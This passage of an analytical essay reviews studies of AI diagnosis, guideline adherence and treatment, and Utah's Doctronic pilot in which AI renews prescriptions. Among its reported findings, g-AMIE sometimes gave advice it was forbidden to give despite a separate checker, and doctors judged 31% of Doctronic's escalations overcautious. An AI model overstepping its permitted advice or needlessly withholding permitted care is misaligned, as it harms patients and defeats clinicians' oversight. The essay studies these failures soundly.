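| In the top seven | 88 (90%) |

A list of seven possibilities that includes the right diagnosis 90% of the time is helpful to a doctor who is about to see the patient. Software treating the patient alone would have to choose a diagnosis, order tests or find a treatment that is safe for several possibilities, so the 56% matters more. AMIE might do better with medical records and test results, which it didn't have. But no diagnostic test confirmed 52 of the final diagnoses, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's list before seeing the patient, so some of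 the agreement may be due to AMIE's influence on them.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and hidden treatment plans with those of the treating doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This wasn't a non-inferiority trial, and with 98 patients it could have missed a real difference in safety. The treating doctors also had AMIE's transcript, the medical record and the chance to examine the patient.

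The researchers reformatted the plans so that raters wouldn't know which came from AMIE, but this only partly worked. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right.

AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading toward the correct diagnosis, and it wasn't more accurate when it was more confident. A rule that escalated cases whenever AMIE was unsure would probably miss many wrong diagnoses. Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a smaller, faster one because the chats had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the swap is one reason the comparison with medical residents is imperfect.

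Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed better after they had seen the doctor, though fewer than half thought that AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Doctors returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16, they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material. In the other 44, they found it helpful in 75% of visits and thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did in 57%. One doctor reported that a patient seemed more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility. No clinician had approved that list before the patient saw it, so even a system that can't prescribe can affect patients.

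Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employs many of its authors. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Supervisors noticed that older people often took longer, because they typed slowly and had more drugs and illnesses to describe.

### When the AI and the doctor disagree

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 visits in June and July 2024 to a virtual urgent care clinic run by the hospital group Cedars-Sinai with the company K Health. The visits were for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms.

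K Health's software combines machine-learning models trained on health records with rules based on guidelines and medical knowledge. It isn't a large language model. It asks a patient about 25 questions in five minutes, reads the medical record, and gives the doctor a suggested diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient gets only some initial information about conditions with similar symptoms. Every patient then has a video visit with a clinician, who makes the decisions. The doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the researchers don't know how often the doctors did so.

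If the software can't determine whether someone needs an emergency department, it suggests considering one and withholds everything else. This happened in 133 of the 639 eligible visits with complete records, or about one in five. The study left these visits out, so its results don't apply to them.

The AI and the doctor agreed in 56.8% of visits, by a strict measure that required the same group of diagnoses, the same drug and dose, the same types of test and the same referrals. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements to find out who was right, and also reviewed 85 of the 262 agreements. Two reviewers scored each case from "optimal" to "potentially harmful", and a third joined if their scores were far apart. A third reviewer was needed in 114 of the disagreements, so the right answer was often not obvious.

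The reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the doctors' decisions in 67.1%, after the results were weighted to represent all 461 visits. They scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the doctor higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in the rest. The AI had its largest lead for urinary symptoms and no lead for vaginal symptoms.

When the AI did better, it was most often because the doctor had skipped a useful test, treated without enough evidence or departed from a guideline, for instance by prescribing antibiotics for a virus. When the doctor did better, the AI had often sent someone to an emergency department unnecessarily, or the patient had changed their story between the questionnaire and the video call, for instance by denying shortness of breath in the chat and then mentioning it to the doctor. Doctors could also see things on video that the questionnaire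 had missed, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye.

The ratings of potential harm are the most relevant to removing the doctor. In about eight visits, the reviewers considered both the AI's recommendation and the doctor's decision potentially harmful. They considered only the AI's recommendation potentially harmful in about four other visits, and only the doctor's decision in about 13. These ratings suggest that following the AI every time would have been slightly safer, but the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

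Several features of the study weaken this result. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and score the cases. Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai, K Health's partner in the clinic, designed the study and controlled its conclusions, but that doesn't remove bias from the scores. The definition of "optimal" also included following guidelines, which favours software with guidelines built in. The study didn't follow up the patients, so nobody knows whether the "potentially harmful" decisions hurt anyone.

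I still consider this decent evidence that doctors in urgent care make many avoidable mistakes and that software could catch some of them. It is much weaker evidence that the software could work alone, because it would then have to detect on its own when a patient's story changed.

### Has a chatbot treated patients alone?

All five systems proposed more than they were allowed to do.

| System | What the AI proposed | What it could do before a clinician decided |
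|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | Tests and a diagnosis | Nothing with patients, because the cases were simulated |
| g-AMIE | A diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient | Take a history from an actor |
| Dr. Hua | A diagnosis and a treatment plan | Question patients and analyse their tests |
| AMIE in Boston | Possible diagnoses and a treatment plan | Tell patients the possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss, while a physician watched |
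| K Health | A diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals | Question patients and give them initial information about possible conditions |

None of them could start a treatment or close a case without a doctor. The direct test would be a randomised trial in which AI alone diagnosed and treated some patients with ordinary medical complaints. None of these studies was such a trial, and it isn't clear that anyone else ran one in 2026. The nearest equivalents are trials of therapy chatbots such as Kai, which had a human support team on call and didn't have to diagnose new patients.

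Google Research's *SymptomAI* randomly assigned 13,917 participants to symptom interviews with one of five AI agents. Because every participant was assigned to an AI agent, the study can show which style of interview produces better diagnoses, but not whether patients would be better or worse off without a doctor.

A more relevant trial is now under way. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* that Google and the healthcare provider Included Health would compare conversational AI with standard practice in virtual care across the United States. The announcement doesn't specify whether a clinician will approve the AI's advice before patients receive it, so even a good result might not show that the AI can work alone.

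## Tests of whether language models follow clinical guidelines

Language models often departed from guidelines in an early test on real hospital records. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with acute abdominal pain. All had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Each model read the patient's account of the illness, then requested examinations, blood tests and scans until it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

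The three models that could do the whole task got 46% to 55% of the diagnoses right. With all the information supplied at the start, they got 59% to 68%. Four doctors who had the same information for 80 of the patients averaged about 89%. In more than a third of cases, one model requested no physical examination, although the guidelines for all four illnesses recommend one. Another often failed to order the enzyme test needed to diagnose pancreatitis. The models also rarely recommended removing part of the bowel when a patient's colon had perforated.

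All the models were versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, because privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google. Newer models would surely avoid some of the failures. The best model tested recognised only 70% of low test results as low, even when the results came with their normal ranges. But newer models also do worse when they have to ask for the facts.

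### Knowing a recommendation and using it

To follow a guideline, a model has to find the right recommendation, determine that it applies to the patient, carry out the steps in order and identify exceptions. Recalling guidelines accurately helps with only some of these tasks.

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, compared how often language models identify guideline recommendations with how often they follow them. The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation around each one. In one task, the model had to identify the recommendation that a conversation relied on. In the other, it had to continue the conversation, and a second model judged whether its reply followed the recommendation. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified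 79% of the recommendations and followed 63%, the best adherence of the eight models. DeepSeek-R1 identified 90% but followed only 50%. All the models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are probably too low for current ones.

In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the model the guideline, so the model did not have to rely on recall. They tested 16 models on 7,458 artificial cases, each with one correct outcome at the end of a series of decisions. The table shows how often three of the models reached that outcome.

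| | Whole case supplied | Model must ask for the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 75% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 65% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 63% | 24% |

Failure to follow the required format may explain part of GPT-5.4's drop, because it completed only 75% of its dialogues that way. It can't explain much of Claude's drop, since Claude completed 99% in the required format.

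Chen and colleagues also scored the order of the steps. Their method lines up the model's steps with the guideline's in sequence, gives each pair a mismatch between 0 and 1, and averages the mismatches. Suppose the guideline's steps are to check potassium, check kidney function and then raise the dose, but the model skips the potassium check. The kidney check and the dose increase each have a mismatch of 0. The method has to pair the guideline's potassium check with the model's kidney check, for a mismatch of, say, 0.8. The average is 0.8 ÷ 3, or about 27%.

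When given the whole case, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average mismatch of any model, at 28%, but Claude reached the correct outcome more often. A model can get most of the steps right and still make a wrong decision that changes the outcome. The average also counts a missed potassium check the same as any other missed step, so it is a poor measure of danger.

### Patients who leave things out

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) concludes that language models are not yet safe for autonomous decision support. Its main argument is that if models struggle to ask for facts, they may be unsafe with patients who don't volunteer them. The paper focuses on triage (deciding how urgently a new patient needs care) with little or no clinician involvement.

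Sivanathan and colleagues give the example of a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot about a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot doesn't ask. It suggests that she has a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. They argue that training rewards models for producing likely and agreeable text, whereas safe triage requires ruling out unlikely but catastrophic illnesses.

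The paper reports no new tests, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. In one, 1,298 members of the public used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what was wrong in a written scenario. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the text directly, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem to them. In another, researchers removed information from 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With only 20% of the history left, models recognised in 13.8% of cases that they couldn't yet decide, compared with 5.2% when they had the full history. In a third study, models accepted invented clinical details and reasoned from them in 50% to 82% of cases.

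GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old, so the first result is weaker evidence about current systems. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* tests whether models escalate serious cases without escalating everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 and GPT-6 Astra 68.8, while Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, worse than a rule that escalates every patient. But the results from Chen and colleagues suggest that models released in 2026 were still weak at asking for information.

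The problem may be easier to fix than Sivanathan and colleagues imply. They cite Google's SymptomAI study, in which agents that interviewed the user systematically before giving an opinion outperformed agents that let the user lead. A developer can require such an interview without a new kind of model. The Sivanathan paper declares no conflict of interest, though eight of its 13 authors list Atman Labs as an affiliation.

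### AMIE over three visits

In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE that asks questions and looks up guidelines. One part talks to the patient and keeps a summary of symptoms, history and possible diagnoses across visits. A slower part writes the treatment plan.

AMIE's planning part had a library of 627 documents from NICE and *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. The library held about five times as much text as the model could process at once. AMIE therefore selected the most relevant documents, about six on average, by writing up to five search queries and comparing them with short summaries of the documents. It then processed the selected documents in full, analysed the patient's case, set goals, drafted four plans and merged them into one. Software kept the output to a fixed structure,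 in which recommendations cited the documents. The process was designed to take no more than a minute.

Actors played the patients in 100 scenarios, each with three text-chat visits. They went through every scenario once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, who could consult the same library. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing who had written them.

| Share of plans rated favourably (AMIE / physicians) | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
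|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment follows the guidelines | 89% / 75% | 91% / 76% | 93% / 81% |
| Treatment is precise enough | 94% / 67% | 90% / 70% | 91% / 70% |
| Avoids inappropriate tests (visits 2 and 3 only) | – | 79% / 83% | 83% / 86% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, and those in the third are not. Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans non-inferior to the physicians', but the analysis they describe tests for differences and has no preset non-inferiority margin.

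The comparison favoured AMIE in some ways. The physicians worked in Canada and India but had to apply British guidance, and a busy doctor may write "start an antibiotic" and choose the dose later, when prescribing. But the visits were only a day or two apart, which helped the physicians remember each patient. Alphabet funded the study. AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, so newer versions would probably do better.

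The study's medication test was harder. It had 600 multiple-choice questions drawn from American and British drug references and checked by pharmacists. On the harder questions, AMIE scored 57.9% when it could look things up. Physicians scored 47.8% with the relevant drug label in front of them, so having the right document didn't guarantee the right answer. On the easier questions the scores were 73.8% and 67.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Google had kept only questions that Gemini couldn't answer without the reference, so they were harder than everyday prescribing questions.

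### What supplying the guideline changes

A November 2026 study from Google, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, separates finding guidance from applying it. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues used software to turn *BMJ Best Practice* articles into decision trees, then generated a patient for each of many paths through the trees. The main test had 3,200 scenarios.

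A Gemini model graded each answer from 1 to 4. An answer scored 4 if it matched the guidance or was an acceptable alternative, such as an equivalent drug of the same class. A 3 was suboptimal but safe, and a 2 had a significant lapse without an immediate risk of severe harm. A 1 was dangerous, such as an answer with an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening sign. The grader gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 AI-written plans.

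The best of the seven Gemini models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored a 4 in 83.1% of scenarios with no reference material. Searching the web and merging four drafts raised that to 84.6%. With the exact section of guidance that the scenario came from, the model scored a 4 in 96.2%. Full articles helped every model less than short excerpts did, probably because an article also contains advice for other kinds of patients.

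When the model had to choose articles by title from a catalogue, it selected the right one in 97.3% of the treatment scenarios, where the diagnosis was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1% of the scenarios where it had to work out the diagnosis. So retrieval is more promising for adjusting a drug's dose than for a first consultation about a vague symptom.

Most errors were omissions of a test specific to the condition, a treatment for a particular subgroup, or a safety check before giving a drug. Even when given the correct excerpt, the models sometimes postponed an action that should have been immediate under the guidance, or gave too much weight to a striking symptom and ignored a numerical cut-off.

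Dangerous answers were rare, at 0.18% to 0.87% depending on the model and set-up. But at a rate of 0.2%, a system that made 100,000 such decisions would make about 200 dangerous ones. The true rate is uncertain because physicians had rated only one of the 200 plans used to check the grader as dangerous.

Nine primary care physicians scored a 4 in 50.5% of 200 scenarios, and in 70.0% after seeing AI advice. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that AI beats doctors. Over half the scenarios involved hospital or specialist care, and physicians write short notes, while a model can easily list every textbook test. Alphabet funded this study too, and Gemini models wrote the scenarios, answered them and graded the answers. The study didn't include Google's largest models or any from other companies.

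### NOHARM: how dangerous are the mistakes?

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much a mistake could hurt a patient, which adherence scores don't show. It used 100 cases based on real questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. The latest version, with tests run in May and June 2026, covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering.

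For every case, three physicians independently rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. An action rated 7 or more belongs in the plan, and leaving it out counts as an error. Actions rated 3 or less should be left out, and those in between have no harm rating. An error counts as potentially severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

The systems made potentially severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Even the worst model was safer than no advice, since doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases.

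These figures are not injury rates. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and the automated grader often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. A clinician might still take an implied step, but software that carried out the plan literally would not, so the strict grading is more appropriate for an autonomous system than for an adviser.

Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the recommendations. Every model did worse on the variants. This is worrying for a system meant to follow a protocol, because patients who meet the same conditions should get the same treatment.

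In a randomised part of the study, 101 physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 or other AI tools than without them. But they often left out good suggestions from the AI, and their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's.

The advantage of specialised tools is not settled. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026), whom Wu and colleagues cite, found that general-purpose models did better than clinical tools on other medical tests. Doximity, which sells one of the specialised tools, advertises that it outranked leading models on NOHARM (Phull, 2026, *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*). Phull is the company's chief medical officer. Some of NOHARM's researchers also have ties to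 AI companies, including consulting for Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Three ways to build the system

A developer can let a model answer from what it learned in training, give it guideline text to read, or pass its actions through fixed rules.

| Design | Where the recommendation comes from | Evidence from these tests | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free model | The model's training | Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 83.1% of scenarios | Outdated or foreign advice; omitted steps |
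| Model with guideline text | A document supplied or found by search | 96.2% with the exact section supplied, less when the model had to find it | Wrong document; wrong part of the right document |
| Model with fixed rules | A protocol that people wrote and checked | None | Wrong inputs; patients the rules don't cover |

Suppose a patient on 20 mg of lisinopril has a blood pressure of 142/88 and had a high potassium level of 5.7 on her last blood test. A model without the guideline may raise the dose to 40 mg in response to the blood pressure, without accounting for the potassium. A model given the guideline is less likely to raise the dose, though the errors Bergamaschi and colleagues found suggest it will sometimes fail to apply the potassium cut-off. With fixed rules, ordinary code compares 5.7 with the protocol's limit, say 5.5, and blocks the increase every time.

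As with the UpDoc insulin software, the rule is reliable only if it receives the correct number. Taking the potassium level directly from the laboratory record rather than from the conversation makes an error less likely.

A filter that blocks dangerous actions can't prevent omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. If the model never orders a potassium test, the filter has no action to block. The rules therefore also have to require some actions, such as automatically booking the next test.

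Fixed rules seem safest for a narrow task such as adjusting one drug, mainly because developers can test them exhaustively. They are much less practical for a whole consultation because nobody can write a rule for every complaint. A second language model could check the first, which Wu and colleagues found can reduce errors if the final reviewer is a strong model. But this is a weaker safeguard than rules written in code, since g-AMIE sometimes gave advice it was forbidden to give despite having a separate checker.

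*MedGuideX* (2026) turns guidelines into executable logic and then trains a model on that logic. Such a model might apply guidelines more reliably, but its answers would still need an outside check because nothing forces it to follow the logic each time.

### When two guidelines disagree

Suppose the man from the first lisinopril example, who has diabetes and a blood pressure of 136/84, lives in France and asks an AI system what to do. The American guideline recommends starting a drug now, the European Society of Cardiology recommends trying three months of lifestyle changes first, and the European Society of Hypertension recommends waiting to start a drug until his blood pressure reaches 140/90.

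A free language model may well give American guidance to someone outside the United States. Bergamaschi and colleagues tested 731 pairs of scenarios in which American and international guidance differed. Without reference material, models scored 11.1 percentage points lower on the international versions than on the American ones. They sometimes used local terms, such as the British emergency number, while applying American criteria.

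Retrieval helps if it finds the right document. Supplying the matching regional edition raised scores on the international versions by 18.9 points, to 77.0%. Supplying the wrong edition lowered scores below those the models achieved with no document. Outdated guidance had the same effect in a separate test. If a search returns both European guidelines for the man in France, the model has two incompatible thresholds, and probably neither document states which one his clinic follows.

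If the model chose a guideline afresh each time, the man might get lisinopril while a neighbour with the same illness and readings was told to exercise. It would be better for the clinic to choose a guideline in advance and for the system to record which edition it applied. If the clinic chooses the European Society of Cardiology's guideline, the system gives the man advice on diet and exercise and books a check in three months. If his blood pressure has fallen enough by then, he may never need the drug.

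This also affects scoring. "Start 10 mg of lisinopril today" is correct by the American guideline and premature by both European ones. A test that simply marks it wrong gives it the same score as a dangerous dose, even though it is a reasonable treatment under another country's rules.

Guidelines for two illnesses in the same patient can conflict, even when both come from the same country. For example, arthritis guidelines may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug that heart failure guidelines warn against. A protocol can give warnings priority over recommendations, which rules out the drug but leaves the patient in pain. The system then needs to find another treatment that both guidelines allow, and should escalate the case if it can't.

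### Telling a justified departure from an error

Good doctors sometimes depart from guidelines, and Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians do so more often than novices. A guideline for one disease may not suit a patient who has several, or who would rather not take another drug. So a high adherence score could even be a bad sign, because the model may be applying guidelines to patients they don't suit.

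Adherence to guidelines is an imperfect measure of good care. In a randomised trial in primary care that Bergamaschi and colleagues cite, an AI adviser improved the quality of treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures within 14 days. However, most of the errors in these tests don't look like thoughtful exceptions to a guideline. Leaving out a safety check before starting a drug, for example, does not reflect a patient's preferences.

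Some tests already allow for more than one legitimate choice. Bergamaschi and colleagues give full marks for an acceptable alternative. NOHARM's physicians rated whether an action would do more good than harm for the patient, so a plan didn't have to match a guideline's wording. In Google's AMIE study, both the system and the physicians had to state whether and how they had deliberately departed from a guideline.

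A recommendation can come with a reason and still be unsafe. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wants to continue the cancer drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a cautious second infusion, citing her wishes and a lack of alternatives. Her wishes were a good reason to look for a safe way to continue, but they didn't make the second infusion safe. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, involving her oncologist and an allergy specialist, and trying the drug again only where intensive care was available. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's response as the stronger one.

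Sivanathan and colleagues also warn that a model's account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. A more reliable test would change the fact given to justify departing from the guideline and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a model does not raise the dose for an 84-year-old and cites her two falls after earlier increases. The tester then gives it the same case without the falls. If the model now raises the dose, the falls affected its decision. If it still does not, the falls were probably not the real reason, and the model may be undertreating older people.

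The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as the patient's occupation, and check that the decision stays the same. NOHARM's variants already do this. For the relevant changes, specialists would have to agree, before seeing any AI answers, on which facts justify departing from the guideline and which actions are then acceptable. If they can't agree on a case, the test shouldn't count either answer as an error, and an autonomous system should probably escalate such cases.

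## Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription looks easy to delegate because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose, and the software only has to decide whether the patient should keep taking it. Utah is testing this with Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. When the pilot became public in January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as the first known American effort to rely on AI alone for renewals. The pilot is meant to reach that stage, but in all the results published so far, a doctor had to approve each renewal before it went to a pharmacy, so the system was still decision support.

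### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, partly to negotiate regulatory mitigation agreements, which are temporary, conditional waivers of specified rules that let a company test an AI product. The office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract for this pilot in October 2025. The final version is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

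For 12 months, Doctronic's AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's existing prescription. The state division that licenses and disciplines health professionals agreed not to treat this as practising without a licence. It also relaxed the telehealth rules. For example, the AI doesn't have to keep medical records and make them available to patients, although Doctronic must log each of the AI's decisions.

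In another waiver, the division agreed not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI, provided that the clinician is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, in which the office assures patients that a licensed professional is responsible for their care and that the licensing standards for these professionals are "untouched". An injured patient could still sue, but the division seems to have given up its power to discipline these clinicians for relying on the AI.

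The agreement leaves federal law, privacy law and patients' legal remedies in place. The office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes 20 mg of lisinopril a day for high blood pressure, and her prescription has run out. All but five of the state's counties have areas with too few primary care doctors, so she tries Doctronic's website instead of waiting for an appointment.

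Doctronic first has to tell the patient that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how she can complain to the state. She creates a free account, and an outside identity service confirms who she is. She then uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it can't, the process stops and she gets an email address for technical support.

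Next, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If a newer prescription shows a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI begins an eight-part assessment. The table lists each part and what the AI can check besides her answers, assuming it has only the label and the Surescripts record.

| What the AI has to establish | What it can check besides her answers |
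|---|---|
| Exact drug, dose, frequency and route | The label and Surescripts |
| The condition the drug is for | Little or nothing |
| Whether the drug is working | Little or nothing |
| New side effects | Little or nothing |
| Interactions with other drugs and supplements | Surescripts, for drugs that pharmacies have dispensed |
| Recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the right blood tests | Little or nothing |
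| Allergies | Little or nothing |
| Symptoms of the condition or from the drug | Little or nothing |

So the AI depends mostly on what she says. Suppose her doctor told her last month to stop taking lisinopril because her potassium was too high, and she misunderstood. Nobody wrote a new prescription, so Surescripts would still show the old one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged this weakness in its May 2026 *Policy Memorandum*, which contrasts the "clinical narrative" in a health record with the mere "fill record" in Surescripts.

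After the assessment, the AI applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to decide whether to renew the drug. The agreement doesn't name any guidelines. It refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for escalation but doesn't list them, so it doesn't specify, for instance, how old a potassium test can be before the AI must stop. Doctronic may have detailed rules of its own, but the agreement the state signed describes a workflow and isn't exact enough to count as a protocol.

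If the AI approves the renewal, the patient's pharmacy gets a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. The AI can't change the dose or start a new drug. It escalates cases that are complex, contradictory or worrying, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. A pharmacist with doubts can also refer the renewal to a Doctronic doctor. Doctronic charges $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

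Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't tell the original prescriber about a renewal. It leaves that to patients, so the prescriber may never find out, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts. After a limited number of renewals, a patient has to see a clinician in person or by video before getting another.

### The drug list

The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries in nine classes. It excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse, and injectable drugs such as insulin. Many entries, such as vitamin D, allergy tablets and fluoride for teeth, carry little risk. Others, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, could seriously harm a patient who took them wrongly or for too long. The list also includes antidepressants, contraceptives and pills for diabetes. State officials say the pilot is for chronic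 conditions, but a few entries, including a cough medicine and a treatment for diarrhoea, are mostly for short-term problems.

The list excludes only some drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the office's memorandum cites their exclusion as a reason that missing health records matter less. The memorandum proposes blood tests for patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which are all on the list. The list also includes lisinopril and spironolactone, which can both raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors check with blood tests.

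### Three phases without pass marks

In phase one, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterwards, so the AI would become autonomous at the start of this phase. In phase three, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the system's performance. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but under the agreement sampling starts only in phase three.

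The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase. Phase one covers the share of requests the AI approves, how often it agrees with the reviewing doctors, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

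None of the benchmarks measures harm to patients, either. Doctronic must report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but it may not hear about much of it. If the woman on lisinopril faints, she will probably call her own doctor, who may not know that Doctronic renewed her prescription.

The agreement as signed counts 250 patients in total towards leaving phase one, but the state has since changed that rule. According to the office's FAQ, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. This fits Becker's report of 250 prescriptions per class. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list moved to phase two.

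That is a clear improvement, but the groups may be too broad. After 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills, every cardiovascular drug on the list could move to phase two, including drugs the AI had rarely handled. And 250 reviews are too few to detect rare harm, even if they all involve the same drug.

### The 500 urgent-care cases

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits that it attached to its proposal. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company also reports that the AI produced no hallucinations and that expert reviewers judged its diagnosis better in 36.1% of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. Hayat wrote the study with seven colleagues, including Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's founders and joint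 chief executives.

The AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses in about 95 cases but different treatment plans in only four, so their plans must have matched in at least 91 cases where they disagreed on the diagnosis. That is possible in urgent care, where many different infections get the same advice to rest and drink fluids, but it also means that matching on treatment is a fairly undemanding test. By the K Health study's stricter measure, AI and doctors agreed in only 56.8% of urgent-care visits.

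Even a perfect score on the 500 urgent-care visits would show little about how well the AI handles renewals. An urgent-care patient has a new complaint and needs a diagnosis, whereas a patient who wants a renewal usually has one already. For a renewal, the AI has to notice if something has changed since a doctor chose the drug, such as a pregnancy, failing kidneys or a second drug that interacts with the first. Most renewal requests are probably fine, so a useful test, unlike the urgent-care visits, would include many that the AI ought to refuse and count how many of those it approved.

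### The first results

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

In May 2026, the state released figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

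At these rates, out of every 1,000 requests the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would question about 65 of them. It would escalate the other 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily. Unnecessary escalations take some time, but the 65 questioned renewals matter more for safety. In phase one, a doctor can ask for a blood test before the patient gets the drug, whereas in phase two the prescription would already be at the pharmacy.

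A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the AI's score but not lower it. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, which implies that neither approved about 22 of the 720. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, a second doctor would probably also have questioned some of the renewals that the first one approved.

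The reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, and they judged each request on the information the AI had collected. High concordance can therefore mislead, because if that information omitted a patient's kidney failure, the doctor and the AI could agree on an unsafe renewal. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could catch such errors if the evaluators check some decisions against patients' full medical records.

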